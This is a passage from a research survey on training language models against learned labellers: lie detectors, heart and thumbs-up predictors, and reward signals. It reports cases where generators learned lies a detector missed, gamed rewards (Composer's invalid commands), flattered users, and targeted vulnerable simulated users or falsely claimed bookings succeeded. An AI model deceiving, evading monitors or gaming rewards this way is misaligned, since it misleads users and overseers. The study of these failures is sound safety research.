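| Gives guidance | 80.7 | 85.5 | 73.2 | 46.5 |
| Makes the next step clear | 97.5 | 96.8 | 80.1 | 38.2 |

DPO seems to have helped slightly if LoMTL grades the replies, but to have done serious damage if GPT-5 does. The share of replies that GPT-5 graded as factually correct also fell, from 84.4% to 66.7%, and the table covers only those replies. No human judged this model's replies, so the study doesn't show which grader was right.

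People compared replies from other models, including GPT-5 and a version of Qwen3-8B trained with DPO. LoMTL's rankings matched theirs with a Cohen's kappa of 0.52, against 0.44 for GPT-5. Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, with 1 for perfect agreement. The people agreed with one another at 0.55 on a related measure, so LoMTL agreed with them almost as much as they agreed with each other. GPT-5 usually ranked its own replies above Qwen's, although people preferred Qwen's in 54.3% of cases. The comparison covered only 105 pairs, and LoMTL's rankings relied partly on GPT-5, which first gave a score of zero to any reply it judged factually wrong.

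Graders trained for the task also did better in other work. In *Towards Reward Modeling for AI Tutors in Math Mistake Remediation*, Petukhova and Kochmar (2026) trained a 0.5-billion-parameter reward model that picked the reply people preferred 74% of the time. Large general-purpose models prompted to do the same did so 58% to 66% of the time. Nobody had yet trained a generator against these graders when they were tested. LoMTL's kappa of 0.52 is a reason to use it as a control, but it doesn't show that LoMTL would remain accurate as a labeller.

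### Measuring disagreement before training

The drug-design dispute suggests measuring how much the classifiers disagree before training, then checking whether they disagree more afterwards. The support company could train its labeller on 50,000 tickets and a control on the other 50,000, then score several thousand replies from the starting generator with both. These replies need no outcomes, so the company can keep sampling until it has enough with very high scores. If it used replies from old tickets instead, the difference between the agents' writing and the generator's would look like an effect of training.

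Suppose the company groups the replies by the labeller's score and finds this:

| Labeller's score | Control's average before training | Share of replies before training | Share after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| about 0.60 | 0.58 | 40% | 10% |
| about 0.80 | 0.70 | 40% | 30% |
| about 0.95 | 0.75 | 20% | 60% |

Before training, the labeller's average is 0.75 and the control's is 0.66, a gap of 0.09. After training, the labeller's average is 0.87. If replies with a given labeller score got the same control scores as before, the control's average would be 0.72 and the gap 0.15. The gap would have grown by two-thirds only because more replies have high labeller scores.

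The company should therefore compare the control's new average with 0.72, not with 0.87. An average of 0.71 would be no cause for alarm. An average of 0.60 would mean that the control now scores replies 0.12 lower, on average, than it used to score replies with the same labeller score. With 1,000 replies, chance would usually move the control's average by less than 0.01, so a drop of 0.12 would be easy to detect. Comparing averages is also stricter than checking whether the new average falls within the range for individual outputs.

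A drop like this doesn't show which classifier is wrong, because the generator may have found a good kind of reply that the control has never seen. A stable gap doesn't show that the labels are right either, because the original 0.09 may already come from replies that the labeller overrates. Holding back half of the tickets also leaves less data for training the labeller. That is probably acceptable for a company with 100,000 tickets, but a chemist with 40 active molecules would have to train the labeller on 20. If the company can get real outcomes for, say, 200 new replies, it should include some that both classifiers score highly, because these could reveal errors that the two classifiers share.

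## Experiments that label training data with a lie detector

In experiments with lie detectors, each prompt contains the facts needed to check the answer, so researchers can tell when the labeller is wrong. They can't tell this from a disagreement between two classifiers about a molecule. The labeller is a simple classifier, and researchers can choose how many lies it misses. This lets them test whether the generator becomes honest or learns to tell the lies that the labeller misses.

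*Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (Cundy and Gleave, 2025) introduces SOLiD (Scalable Oversight via Lie Detector). Human reviewers who give feedback for training will reward a pleasing answer if they don't notice that it is false. Having experts check every answer would cost too much, so SOLiD uses a classifier to choose which answers they check.

### How the labels are made

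The experiments use DolusChat, a set of about 65,000 examples written by language models. Each example contains background facts for an AI assistant, a user's question, an honest answer and a deceptive one. In one example, the assistant works for an entertainment app whose log shows that it recommended unsuitable content to children. When the company's finance chief asks whether anything unusual has happened, the honest answer reports the incident and the deceptive one denies it. Cundy and Gleave count an answer as deceptive if it contradicts the supplied facts, so they don't have to establish what the model believes or intends.

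They proceed in five steps:

1. Train the detector on 5% of the examples, with the correct labels. The detector is a logistic regression, one of the simplest classifiers. It reads the language model's hidden states, also called *activations*, and estimates the probability that the answer is a lie.
2. Use the detector to label another 90% of the examples. If it flags an answer, an expensive reviewer checks it and recognises any lie. If it doesn't, a cheap reviewer judges the answer and tends to prefer lies. A fixed rule simulates both reviewers.
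3. Fine-tune Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on the preferred answers. The result is the reference model.
4. Train the generator, either with DPO on the labelled pairs or with GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization). For GRPO, they first train a reward model on the same pairs. The generator then writes eight answers to each prompt and learns from how their rewards compare.
5. Test the generator on the remaining 5% of the examples. GPT-4o judges whether each new answer is deceptive, and its judgements matched human labels 91% of the time.

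The detector's *true positive rate*, or detection rate, is the share of lies it flags. Its *false positive rate* is the share of honest answers it flags. Lowering the threshold raises both. A threshold chosen to flag 0.1% of honest answers caught about 68% of lies, and one chosen to flag 1% caught about 91%. Catching more than 99% of lies meant flagging over 10% of honest answers.

The simulated reviewers give an honest answer a reward of 1, a lie that the detector missed a reward of 2, and a lie that it caught a reward of −1. The probability that the lie becomes the preferred answer in a pair is

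$$P(\text{lie preferred}) = \frac{e^{R_{\text{lie}}}}{e^{R_{\text{lie}}} + e^{R_{\text{truth}}}}.$$

For a missed lie this is $e^2/(e^2 + e^1) \approx 73\%$. For a caught lie it is $e^{-1}/(e^{-1} + e^1) \approx 12\%$. (Cundy and Gleave print 5% for the caught lie, but their formula gives 12%.)

If the detector catches a share $t$ of the lies, the lie is preferred in $0.12\,t + 0.73\,(1-t)$ of the pairs, which is less than half once $t$ exceeds about 38%. A generator that couldn't distinguish missed lies from caught ones should therefore learn to be honest even with a mediocre detector. The table compares the labels with what three trained generators did on 100 test prompts. The third column is calculated from the formula.

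| Training | Lies caught by the detector | Pairs in which the lie was preferred | Lies told by the trained generator |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 95% | 15% | 8% |
| GRPO | 57% | 38% | 93% |
| DPO | 82% | 23% | 15% |

Before any of this training, Llama lied in about 22% of its answers. In the second row, the labels favoured the truthful answer in most pairs, yet the generator lied almost all the time, because it had learned to tell the particular lies that the detector missed.

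### A high detection rate

With GRPO, the detection rate largely determined how honest the generators were. Those trained with a sensitive detector were mostly honest, while those trained with a weak one lied in over 85% of their answers. The change was abrupt, but the exact threshold is uncertain. Cundy and Gleave place it at a detection rate of about 70% in one passage, 75% in another and 60% in a third.

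A sensitive detector removes the incentive for most lies and leaves fewer examples of the missed lies that are still rewarded. About 25,000 of the 58,500 training pairs contain a missed lie when the detection rate is 57%, but only about 2,900 do when it is 95%. With so few examples, the reward model has trouble learning to distinguish missed lies from caught ones, so the generator is less able to learn the difference from it.

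A better reward model can make the trained model less honest. Cundy and Gleave trained a second reward model directly on the rewards, so it learned which lies the detector had caught, whereas the usual reward model learned only which answer in each pair was preferred. With the second reward model, GRPO needed a detection rate above about 75% to produce honest generators, compared with about 60% with the usual one. A developer who improves the reward model may therefore also need a more sensitive detector.

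However, Cundy and Gleave doubt that scarce examples fully explain the abrupt change. When the detection rate fell from 88% to 70%, the share of missed lies that this second reward model recognised rose from about 35% to 55%, but the generator's rate of lying rose much more, from about 25% to 90%.

### A strong KL penalty

The KL penalty may explain part of the jump. Suppose the reference model lies with probability $q$, and lies earn $\Delta$ more reward than honest answers on average. With a KL penalty of strength $\beta$, the best possible generator lies with probability $q'$, where

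$$\frac{q'}{1-q'} = \frac{q}{1-q}\; e^{\Delta/\beta}.$$

If a reference model lies 20% of the time, $\beta$ is 0.1 (the default in these experiments) and lies receive 0.3 more reward than honest answers, the optimal generator lies 83% of the time. If lies receive 0.3 less reward, it lies 1% of the time. A modest change in the learned reward can therefore turn a mostly honest generator into a mostly dishonest one. With $\beta$ at 0.5, the two rates are 31% and 12%. These figures are only a rough guide because the calculation treats all lies as one type and assumes that training reaches the optimum.

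The experiments fit this pattern. At a detection rate of about 68%, about 90% of the answers from generators trained by GRPO with a KL penalty coefficient $\beta$ below 0.05 were lies that the detector missed. Lying became much less common as $\beta$ increased. At about 91%, $\beta$ mattered far less. The KL penalty could therefore determine whether the generator was honest, whereas in the experiments with gold models it did little that stopping early wouldn't have done.

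The penalty pulls the generator towards whatever the reference model does, so it works only if the reference model is honest. A strong penalty may also make the model less useful, but these experiments can't measure that effect because DolusChat doesn't rate how helpful an honest answer is. Cundy and Gleave also question whether developers of the largest models would accept a strong penalty, since recent training methods for reasoning models use ever lower values of $\beta$.

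### Less exploration

DPO produced honest generators under a wider range of conditions than GRPO did. At realistic detection rates, fewer than 25% of the DPO generators' answers were deceptive, and this share rose gradually as the detector got weaker. Both methods used the same prompts and labelled pairs, so the difference comes from the training method.

Cundy and Gleave attribute the difference between GRPO and DPO to exploration. GRPO scores eight of the generator's own answers to every prompt, so if one of them is a lie that earns a high reward, the generator learns to tell more like it. DPO trains on only one fixed pair per prompt, which makes it much harder for the generator to learn what the missed lies have in common. The feedback on fresh outputs that helped Lanchantin and colleagues' chat models can therefore also help a generator learn which lies the detector misses.

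This is good but limited evidence that DPO on a fixed dataset is safer with a weak detector. Llama started at 22%, so a result just under 25% means that DPO preserved the model's honesty more than it improved it. Cundy and Gleave tested DPO's sensitivity to the KL penalty only at a detection rate of about 90%. DPO seemed insensitive there, with deception below 10% even when $\beta$ was tiny, but the penalty made little difference to GRPO at that rate either. They also didn't test DPO in rounds, where a developer keeps sampling new answers and labelling them with the same detector. This brings back some of the exploration that plain DPO lacks.

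### Larger models

A more capable generator might be better at finding the detector's blind spots, but its activations might also make lies easier to detect. Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning*, tested which effect is stronger, using Llama models with 1 billion to 405 billion parameters and Qwen models with 0.6 billion to 32 billion. They trained with a variant of GRPO and adjusted the KL penalty during training to keep every generator at about the same KL divergence from its starting model, because models of different sizes move different distances when the penalty coefficient $\beta$ is fixed.

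Their main measure is *undetected deception*, the share of all answers that are deceptive and that the detector misses at a fixed threshold. At a detection rate of 99%, undetected deception fell from 34% for the smallest Llama to 14% for the largest. The downward trend was clear at detection rates of 80% and above, but weak below that. Qwen models showed a similar but noisier pattern. Cundy and Gleave had found no clear trend with model size, but they had compared only models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters.

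Some of the improvement comes from larger models being less deceptive before any of this training. The smallest models gave deceptive answers about 80% of the time and the largest less than 20%, partly because small models often make up details that the prompt doesn't support. Hollinsworth and colleagues found that a generator's undetected deception depended about equally on how deceptive its reference model was and on how strongly its reward model preferred missed lies. At detection rates of 80% or less, larger reward models preferred missed lies more strongly, but larger reference models made up for this by lying less.

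The method still helped the larger models, which ended with less undetected deception than their reference models at detection rates of 90% and above. But 14% is still about one answer in seven. Hollinsworth and colleagues also had the resources for only one run at each detection rate with the largest model, and they kept the KL divergence fairly low, so the trend might not hold under more aggressive training.

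The two studies' rates aren't directly comparable, because Hollinsworth and colleagues gave GPT-4o stricter instructions for judging answers. They applied both sets of instructions to 200 answers from an 8-billion-parameter model trained at a detection rate of 70%. Under the original instructions, 57.5% of the answers were classified as deceptive, compared with 74.0% under the stricter ones. The two verdicts differed in 33 cases, and a person who didn't know which instructions had produced which verdict agreed with the stricter one in 28 of them. Cundy and Gleave's figures for trained generators may therefore be too low.

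### Labelling without the expensive reviewer

Suppose a developer has 120,000 answers, of which 10% are lies. Cundy and Gleave estimate that a detector trained on 300 lies could catch 80% of lies while flagging 5% of honest answers. Finding those 300 lies takes about 3,000 expert checks, and reviewing everything the detector flags takes another 15,000. If the experts instead checked 18,000 answers chosen at random, they would find only 15% of the lies. With the rewards used here, lying indiscriminately increases the average reward unless the experts catch at least a third of lies, so random checks would teach the generator to lie.

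The detector's advantage over random checks depends on lies being fairly rare. Half of the answers in the main experiments were lies, so a detector that caught 80% of them and flagged 1% of honest answers would send about 40% of all answers for review. Checking 40% of answers at random would also remove the incentive to lie, without giving the generator a detector to exploit.

A variant called SOLiD-Defer drops the expensive reviewer after the detector is trained. It gives every flagged answer a reward of −1 without checking whether the answer is a lie. This is closer to the support company's method, because the detector's label is final for every flagged answer. With 60,000 lies among the 120,000 answers, it avoids 48,600 expert checks.

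The drawback is that honest answers flagged by mistake now count as bad. In Cundy and Gleave's preliminary runs, SOLiD-Defer did about as well as the original method at detection rates up to 90%, but one generator trained at a 95% detection rate lied much more often. They suspected that the false positives had given the reward model extra information about the detector. Hollinsworth and colleagues didn't see this increase, and their rates of undetected deception were roughly 10% to 20% with both methods at detection rates of 90% and above.

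They got similar results even with a detector that flagged about half of all honest answers. The reward formula may explain why. If the detector flags both answers in a pair, the label is random, and if it flags only the honest one, the lie is preferred 95% of the time. The second case is very rare, because the detector catches 99% of lies. The labels are much noisier, but if the detector's mistakes on the two answers are independent, the honest answer is still preferred in about 69% of pairs.

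### Training data that match the task

Hollinsworth and colleagues trained the detectors in their main experiments on the same dataset that the detectors later labelled. False positives rose sharply when the training data differed from the data being labelled. In one test, they trained the detector on DolusChat's ready-made answers, then used it to label answers written by the model being trained. At high detection rates, it flagged more than half of the 8-billion-parameter Llama's honest answers. In another test, they trained the detector on MASK, a dataset of about 1,000 examples that pressure a model to say something false. At a detection rate of 90%, it flagged over 30% of the Qwen models' honest answers.

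Undetected deception with the MASK detectors stayed close to the level with a matching detector, at least for larger models and high detection rates. The MASK detectors mainly increased the cost of review. If 10% of 120,000 answers are lies, a detector that catches 90% of lies and flags 30% of honest answers will send 10,800 lies and 32,400 honest answers to the expensive reviewer. SOLiD-Defer would avoid that expense, but its labels would be noisier.

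Hollinsworth and colleagues recommend collecting diverse detector data that represent the task. Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, give a reason to think diversity alone won't be enough. They fine-tuned language models to judge whether an answer was a lie, using twelve ways of getting models to lie. On types of lie included in the training data, the detectors' AUC rose from 0.60 to 0.95. On other types it reached only 0.70 to 0.75, barely better than asking a model that hadn't been fine-tuned. Training on more types didn't improve detection of the types still left out. The result may not apply exactly to separate classifiers trained on activations, because these detectors gave their verdicts as text, but it suggests that a developer needs examples of the lies that will actually occur.

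Those examples can be hard to get. To collect lies in a model's own words, Hollinsworth and colleagues mostly had to instruct it to deceive. Their detectors ranked an instructed lie above the honest answer to the same prompt 90% to 100% of the time. For lies the model told without instruction, they did so only 53% to 72% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. At its normal threshold, the detector flagged only 9% of these lies from the 8-billion-parameter model and 2% from the 70-billion-parameter one.

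Some of the missed cases were borderline, with "deceptive" answers that disclosed the damaging fact almost as plainly as the honest ones, so the detector may not be as bad as these figures imply. But developers mainly want to prevent lies that nobody asked for, and a detection rate measured on instructed or ready-made lies is weak evidence of how many of those a detector would catch.

### The dispute over training on a monitor

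Many safety researchers object to any use of a monitor in training. A developer needs some way to tell whether the trained model is honest, and a lie detector is most informative if it had no influence on the training. Once the labels depend on it, a low score could mean that the model is honest or that it has learned to tell lies the detector misses. For example, the generator trained at a 57% detection rate lied in 93% of its answers, and nearly all of them scored below the threshold used in training. A developer who checked only that detector would have thought the training had succeeded, whereas the same detector might have revealed the problem if it had been kept out of training.

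Supporters reply that every training signal is an imperfect proxy, including human approval. In these experiments the cheap reviewer prefers lies 73% of the time without a warning, so leaving out the detector isn't a safe default. Experiments can settle whether a signal from a model's activations is riskier than one from its text. FAR.AI, the organisation behind both SOLiD studies, argues in *The Promise of White-Box Tools for Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* that detectors which read a model's own activations can draw on knowledge the model doesn't reveal, and would reduce the need for ever more powerful outside monitors as models improve.

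How the developer uses the detector may matter too. Hollinsworth and colleagues use it only to label data, and say this avoids the problems of using its score as a direct penalty in reinforcement learning. This claim is too optimistic, because Cundy and Gleave also used their detector only for labelling and still trained models that lied in most of their answers. In other experiments on training against monitors, some models learned to avoid detection, while others stayed honest when the penalty was strong enough.

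The fear that training ruins the detector has only partial support so far. In the run with 93% lies, many of the lies still scored well above honest answers, so a lower threshold would have caught them, though with more false positives. Hollinsworth and colleagues also trained new detectors on the activations of their finished generators. These gave about the same rates of undetected deception as the original detectors, which suggests that training hadn't made the activations harder to read. The new detectors probably did no better because they had learned from the same examples and missed the same kinds of lies.

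Cundy and Gleave recommend keeping a separate monitor out of training to check whether the generator has adapted to the detector.

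## Evidence from user reactions, in live products and in simulation

Unlike the prompts in the lie-detector experiments, user reactions don't come with the facts needed to check a reply. A heart or a thumbs-up shows that somebody liked the reply. A company that trains on predicted reactions can go wrong in two ways.

The label can be wrong because the labeller misjudges the user's reaction. For example, it may approve a reply that falsely says "I've corrected this on our side", and the customer reopens the ticket the next day. Even when the labeller judges the reaction correctly, the outcome can be wrong because the reaction is a poor measure of what the user needs. A ticket may stay closed, for example, because the customer gave up.

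Retraining the labeller on real reactions to new replies reduces wrong labels, but it does not help if the reaction is the wrong thing to optimise for. In that case, a more accurate labeller can do more harm, because the generator gets better at producing that reaction.

### Meta's heart reactions

The Meta classifier introduced earlier predicts whether a chatbot's message will receive a heart, which happens to about one message in a thousand. Han and colleagues chose hearts over thumbs-up partly because hearts were more closely associated with users coming back. When the share of messages a user hearted on the first day was ten percentage points higher, the odds that the user was still active in days 8 to 14 were 8% higher, compared with 5% for thumbs-up. People who already like chatbots may be more likely both to give hearts and to return, so this doesn't show that getting more hearts makes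 users stay.

The labeller was an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3, trained on a million messages with the resampling described earlier. On 5,000 later conversations its AUC was 0.85. The researchers also tested it on ten chat models that Meta had tried on live users, none trained directly for hearts. They used it to score each model's replies to the same 10,000 prompts, and the average score had a correlation of 0.95 with the change in the rate at which live users gave hearts. With only ten models, the usual 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.80 to 0.99.

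They then fine-tuned Llama 3 70B with three reward models, one each for helpfulness, safety and hearts. The generator wrote four replies to each prompt and learned from the best-scoring one, with a KL penalty. Helpfulness had a weight of 0.7 and safety 0.3 throughout, while the weight on hearts was 0, 0.1 or 0.3. Finally, Meta assigned live users at random to one of the three models, and each model answered at least a million prompts:

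| Weight on hearts | Helpfulness score | Unsafe replies | Wrongful refusals | Replies with "bye" | Live heart rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.53 | 11.4% | 14.9% | 0.72% | – |
| 0.1 | 1.46 | 12.8% | 13.8% | 2.0% | +9.7% |
| 0.3 | 1.28 | 12.7% | 14.6% | 2.8% | +28% |

Random assignment makes this good evidence that training on the labeller's scores caused the rise in hearts, from about 1,000 per million replies to about 1,280 at the highest weight. The smaller gain is less certain, with a 95% interval from about 1% to 19%. That interval is probably too narrow, because the calculation treats every message as independent, although one user can send many.

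The average helpfulness score fell by 16% at the highest weight, so Han and colleagues' description of the training as maintaining helpfulness and safety is generous. The helpfulness score comes from another reward model, so it is also a proxy. On prompts designed to provoke unsafe replies, the share of such replies rose by about the same amount at both weights. The researchers preferred the 0.1 version as the better balance.

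### Needless goodbyes

At the highest weight, the generator sometimes said goodbye at every turn when a user typed gibberish. The 0.1 version had a milder form of this problem. In one example, it answered a greeting by saying it had been nice chatting. Both versions asked about half as many follow-up questions as the model trained without hearts.

Hearts often come at the end of a conversation, so a message containing "bye" was twice as likely to get one as the average message in the training data. That pattern held in old conversations, but a generator can also say goodbye when the user wants to continue.

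If the needless goodbyes earned no hearts, they were wrong labels. If users did give them hearts, the fault lay in the outcome. Han and colleagues don't report hearts for those messages separately, so the study can't settle which it was. Overall, the labeller seems to have stayed fairly accurate. Its average score rose by 18% and 33% in the two versions, and both figures fall within the uncertainty around the live results. (The comparison is rough, because the scores come from resampled data.)

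Goodbyes also explain little of the 28% gain. They appeared in about 2.1% more replies than before. If each had twice the average chance of a heart, they would add only about 2% to the total. More of the gain probably came from the warmer tone the researchers noticed when reading the replies. Hearts rose most in role-play, relationship support and casual chat.

**A labeller that forecasts well could still be gamed.** The correlation of 0.95 came from models that had not been trained on the labeller's scores, so nothing had pushed them towards replies that it overrated. Suppose a needless goodbye never gets a heart, but the labeller scores it as if it had twice the average chance of getting one. If such goodbyes make up 0.5% of one model's replies and 0.7% of another's, the error distorts the comparison by 0.4% of the average heart rate, too little to notice. If training raised their share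 to 30%, the labeller would overstate the model's heart rate by 60% of that average.

If the labeller's error is about the same for every model, it barely affects the correlation between models, even if it is large for each reply. Han and colleagues suggest using the labeller, alongside other checks, to block releases that would reduce hearts. Their evidence supports this for models that weren't trained on the labeller's scores, but gives much less reason to trust the labeller on a generator that was. A high correlation with hearts also can't show that getting hearts is worthwhile.

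Another difficulty is that the live test counted hearts per message, a rate that rises when conversations get shorter even if users give no more hearts. If 1% of conversations receive one heart and the average conversation contains ten replies, the rate is one heart per thousand replies. If conversations shorten to eight replies and the same 1% receive a heart, the rate rises by 25%. A generator that asks fewer questions and says goodbye more often could plausibly shorten conversations. Counting hearts per user would have avoided the problem.

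*When Both Sides Adapt* (2026) describes a related weakness of live tests. Users change what they ask in response to earlier replies, so a model can raise its score by encouraging prompts it handles well, without answering any given prompt better. A warmer chatbot might attract more of the companionship chats in which hearts are common.

### Refusals and facts

The labeller gave low scores to some refusals even when refusing was the right response. This was mostly undesirable, but users rarely give a heart to a reply that turns them down, so a labeller that predicts hearts accurately should score refusals low. Han and colleagues tried using a safety classifier to remove such cases from the training data, but the bias barely changed, so they left the data unfiltered and relied on the separate safety reward.

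The labeller was also poor at distinguishing true answers from false ones. Either hearts are a poor measure of accuracy, or the labeller predicts them poorly, or both. Users gave hearts to factual answers they believed were correct, and if they often can't tell whether an answer is correct, even a perfect predictor of hearts would reward convincing errors. An 8-billion-parameter model may also miss errors that users do notice. The researchers concluded that the labeller was probably useful only for improving tone and style.

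For future work, they propose rewarding hearts only when the helpfulness score is already high, instead of adding the two scores, which lets enough extra warmth make up for an unhelpful reply. The condition would prevent this only to the extent that the helpfulness model gives low scores to replies with needless goodbyes.

### Other companies that trained on reactions

*CharacterFlywheel* (2026), a report on chatbots in production, reaches a more negative conclusion about the same approach. Its developers trained models to predict whether a user would continue the conversation or give a thumbs-up. In a small study, the predictions agreed well with the developers' usual preference model. The developers nevertheless judged them unsuitable as a direct reward in reinforcement learning, for these reasons:

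- Users often skip the thumbs-up on a clarifying question and give it to the final answer, so the predictor favours long answers over questions.
- Thumbs-up cluster at the end of conversations, where flattery and farewells are common.
- Some activities, such as romantic role-play, have a different ratio of positive to negative reactions from others, such as image generation. The predictor can score well by recognising the activity.
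- The predictor gives too much weight to how satisfied the user already seemed before the latest reply.

After a failed experiment, they used these scores only to help rank candidate replies in rejection sampling. As with preference pairs, comparing replies to the same message cancels the last two errors, because they depend on the conversation, but it does not cancel the bias towards farewells.

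The software company Cursor trains its coding assistant, Composer, on real users' responses and can release a new version every five hours. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues' *Improving Composer through real-time RL* reports a live comparison in which 2.28% more of the assistant's edits stayed in the user's code and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%. Whether an edit stays in the code reflects what a programmer needs more closely than whether the programmer liked the message.

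Training still exposed two faults in the reward. Cursor had been discarding examples that contained an invalid tool command, so Composer learned to issue invalid commands on tasks it was likely to fail, which let it avoid the penalty. Cursor then counted these cases as failures. Later, Composer began asking clarifying questions to avoid risky edits, because it received no penalty for code it didn't write. Cursor noticed that the number of edits was falling and changed the reward.

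Fresh reactions from real users would not have fixed either problem, because the fault lay in how the company turned behaviour into a reward. This step matters a great deal. For example, thumbs-up predictors undervalued clarifying questions, while Cursor's reward encouraged too many of them.

*Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation* (2026) builds on Meta's study by predicting several user behaviours over several periods instead of one reaction. A developer could then see which behaviour the generator was exploiting and give it a negative weight. This should help with farewells that increase heart reactions but end conversations early. Somebody still has to decide which behaviours are good for users.

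### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, that flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. The company began withdrawing it three days later. In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gave a fuller account on 2 May. The update had added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data, along with changes involving memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI's "early assessment" was that together they may have made the model more flattering by weakening the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. OpenAI thought user feedback had probably amplified the shift, since users sometimes favour agreeable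 replies.

This establishes that the thumbs signal was one of several changes and that OpenAI considered it a likely contributor, but not how much it contributed. To measure that, OpenAI would have needed to train the same update without the signal and compare the two, and it describes no such test. OpenAI also doesn't say whether a trained classifier turned the thumbs into a reward. A company post-mortem can reveal decisions and internal warnings that outsiders would otherwise never see, but outsiders can't check its account of the cause.

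The release process is better documented than the cause. OpenAI's automated tests looked good, and users in a small live test seemed to like the model. Some expert testers said that its behaviour felt slightly off, but the company had no launch test for flattery and decided to trust the users. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), published in *The New York Times*, drew on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. Four of them said that users in the live test had preferred this version's replies and were more likely to return each day.

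The evidence suggests that the problem was mainly predicting the wrong outcome, user approval. Real users in the test approved of the model, so a better predictor of their approval would have favoured the same update. However, many vocal users complained once everyone had it. The test group may have differed from them, or people may have enjoyed the flattery at first and then tired of it. If they tired of it, a thumbs-up was a poor guide even to what the same users would think a few days later.

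Hill and Valentino-DeVries report an internal OpenAI finding, firmer than what the company published, that training had given too much weight to exchanges that users liked. They also report that OpenAI went back to its late-March version. Chief executive Sam Altman's complaint that the last couple of updates had been too sycophantic covered that version too, so a signal added in April can't explain that version's flattery.

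OpenAI wrote in *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (August 2025) that it had changed how it used feedback and was improving its measures of long-term usefulness, but it gave no details of the change in training. It also said that it pays attention to whether people return daily, weekly or monthly. According to the employees, the withdrawn update had done well on daily return, so that measure alone would not have stopped it. The same limitation applies to Meta's use of return rates to justify training on hearts.

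### Goblins in ChatGPT

A later episode at OpenAI involved a faulty reward that was not based on user reactions. After the release of GPT-5.1, ChatGPT's use of the word "goblin" rose by 175%. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces much of this increase to a reward meant to encourage an optional "Nerdy" personality. In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI examined, the reward tended to be higher for replies containing "goblin" or "gremlin" than for replies to the same task without either word.

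The Nerdy personality produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's replies but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins, or about 78 times as many per reply as elsewhere. During training, mentions also rose by nearly the same proportion in replies without the Nerdy instructions as in replies with them. OpenAI then reused some model-written replies as training data for later models. Although GPT-5.5 never launched with the Nerdy personality, it mentioned goblins more than GPT-5.4 had.

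This resembles a wrong label, because the reward was meant to score style and creature words are a poor measure of style. The evidence about the cause is stronger than in the GPT-4o case, since OpenAI compared the reward's scores for similar outputs. The support company could do the same by looking for phrases that became more common during training and checking whether the labeller scores replies to the same message higher when they contain those phrases. It would still need real outcomes to learn whether the higher scores were deserved.

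### Simulated users who could be manipulated

Before these episodes, *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) had tested what happens when some users reward harmful replies. The generator was Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which had already been through safety training. In each round of training, the current generator talked to simulated users, whose feedback came from another language model. The simulation marked especially good or bad conversations with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and KTO trained the generator on those labels.

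In one setting, users told a therapy chatbot that they wanted to do something harmful, such as returning to drug use, and gave a thumbs-up if it encouraged them. In another, a chatbot tried to book a ticket and the booking system returned an error that the user couldn't see. Before training, the generator almost always behaved well in both settings. Within a few rounds of training, it was encouraging harm in the first and claiming in the second that the booking had succeeded.

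The researchers then let only some of the therapy users reward harmful encouragement. These users' background descriptions suggested that they were gullible or dependent on the chatbot, while the other users seemed independent and gave sensible feedback. Even when only 2% of users were open to manipulation, the generator learned to encourage harm with them and behave properly with everyone else, because it could earn approval from both groups only by treating them differently. This happened even when the vulnerable users weren't described as gullible, as long as the generator had some clue to who they were.

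A generator that behaves badly only with vulnerable users is hard to detect from averages. If those users make up 2% of the total, the other 98% of conversations look fine. In the 2% case, standard tests for flattery and toxicity showed no difference from the original model.

Mixing ordinary safety data into training did little to prevent the harmful behaviour, even when safety data made up as much as 75% of the total. But it improved scores on the standard tests, which made the generator look safer than it was.

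Williams and colleagues also used GPT-4o-mini to remove conversations it classified as harmful before KTO training. This often helped, but in the booking setting the generator stopped falsely claiming that bookings had succeeded and began talking users out of booking, for example by raising doubts about the weather. GPT-4o-mini detected the false claims much more readily than the subtler discouragement. The users' thumbs ratings therefore led to the wrong outcome, and the filter added wrong labels of its own.

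KTO trained directly on the simulated users' reactions, with no trained model predicting them, so the original failure can't have come from a predictor misjudging a reaction. Williams and colleagues expected other training methods to produce similar results, and a preliminary test with a different method did. Larger models from another family, with up to 27 billion parameters, also became more harmful.

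The simulation shows that training can find and target a small vulnerable group if its members reward harm. It can't show how many real people reward harm, or how clearly a real conversation identifies them. The researchers chose the situations and wrote the instructions for the simulated feedback. In one setting, which they call unrealistic, users who followed harmful advice always had a good experience at first.

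### What real conversations added

Later evidence from real users supports part of the concern. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) searched 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude for ones that might distort a user's beliefs, replace the user's own moral judgement or lead to actions against the user's values. Severe cases were rare. The most common, severe potential to distort beliefs, appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand.

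In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential for any of the three harms received thumbs-up more often than average. On artificial prompts, a preference model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies also sometimes preferred the riskier reply. The user ratings are direct evidence that thumbs-up are a poor measure of outcomes, because they came from users rather than from a model's predictions.

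Waiting for later feedback would catch only some of these cases. Some users who had sent partners or relatives messages that Claude wrote said in the same conversation that they regretted sending them. But most users who had acted on a false belief endorsed by Claude still held that belief. Sharma and colleagues mainly measured the potential for harm, and users choose which conversations to rate, so the study doesn't show how often users' approval conflicts with their welfare in general. It also doesn't show that training on feedback caused the behaviour, or that Claude had learned to target anyone.

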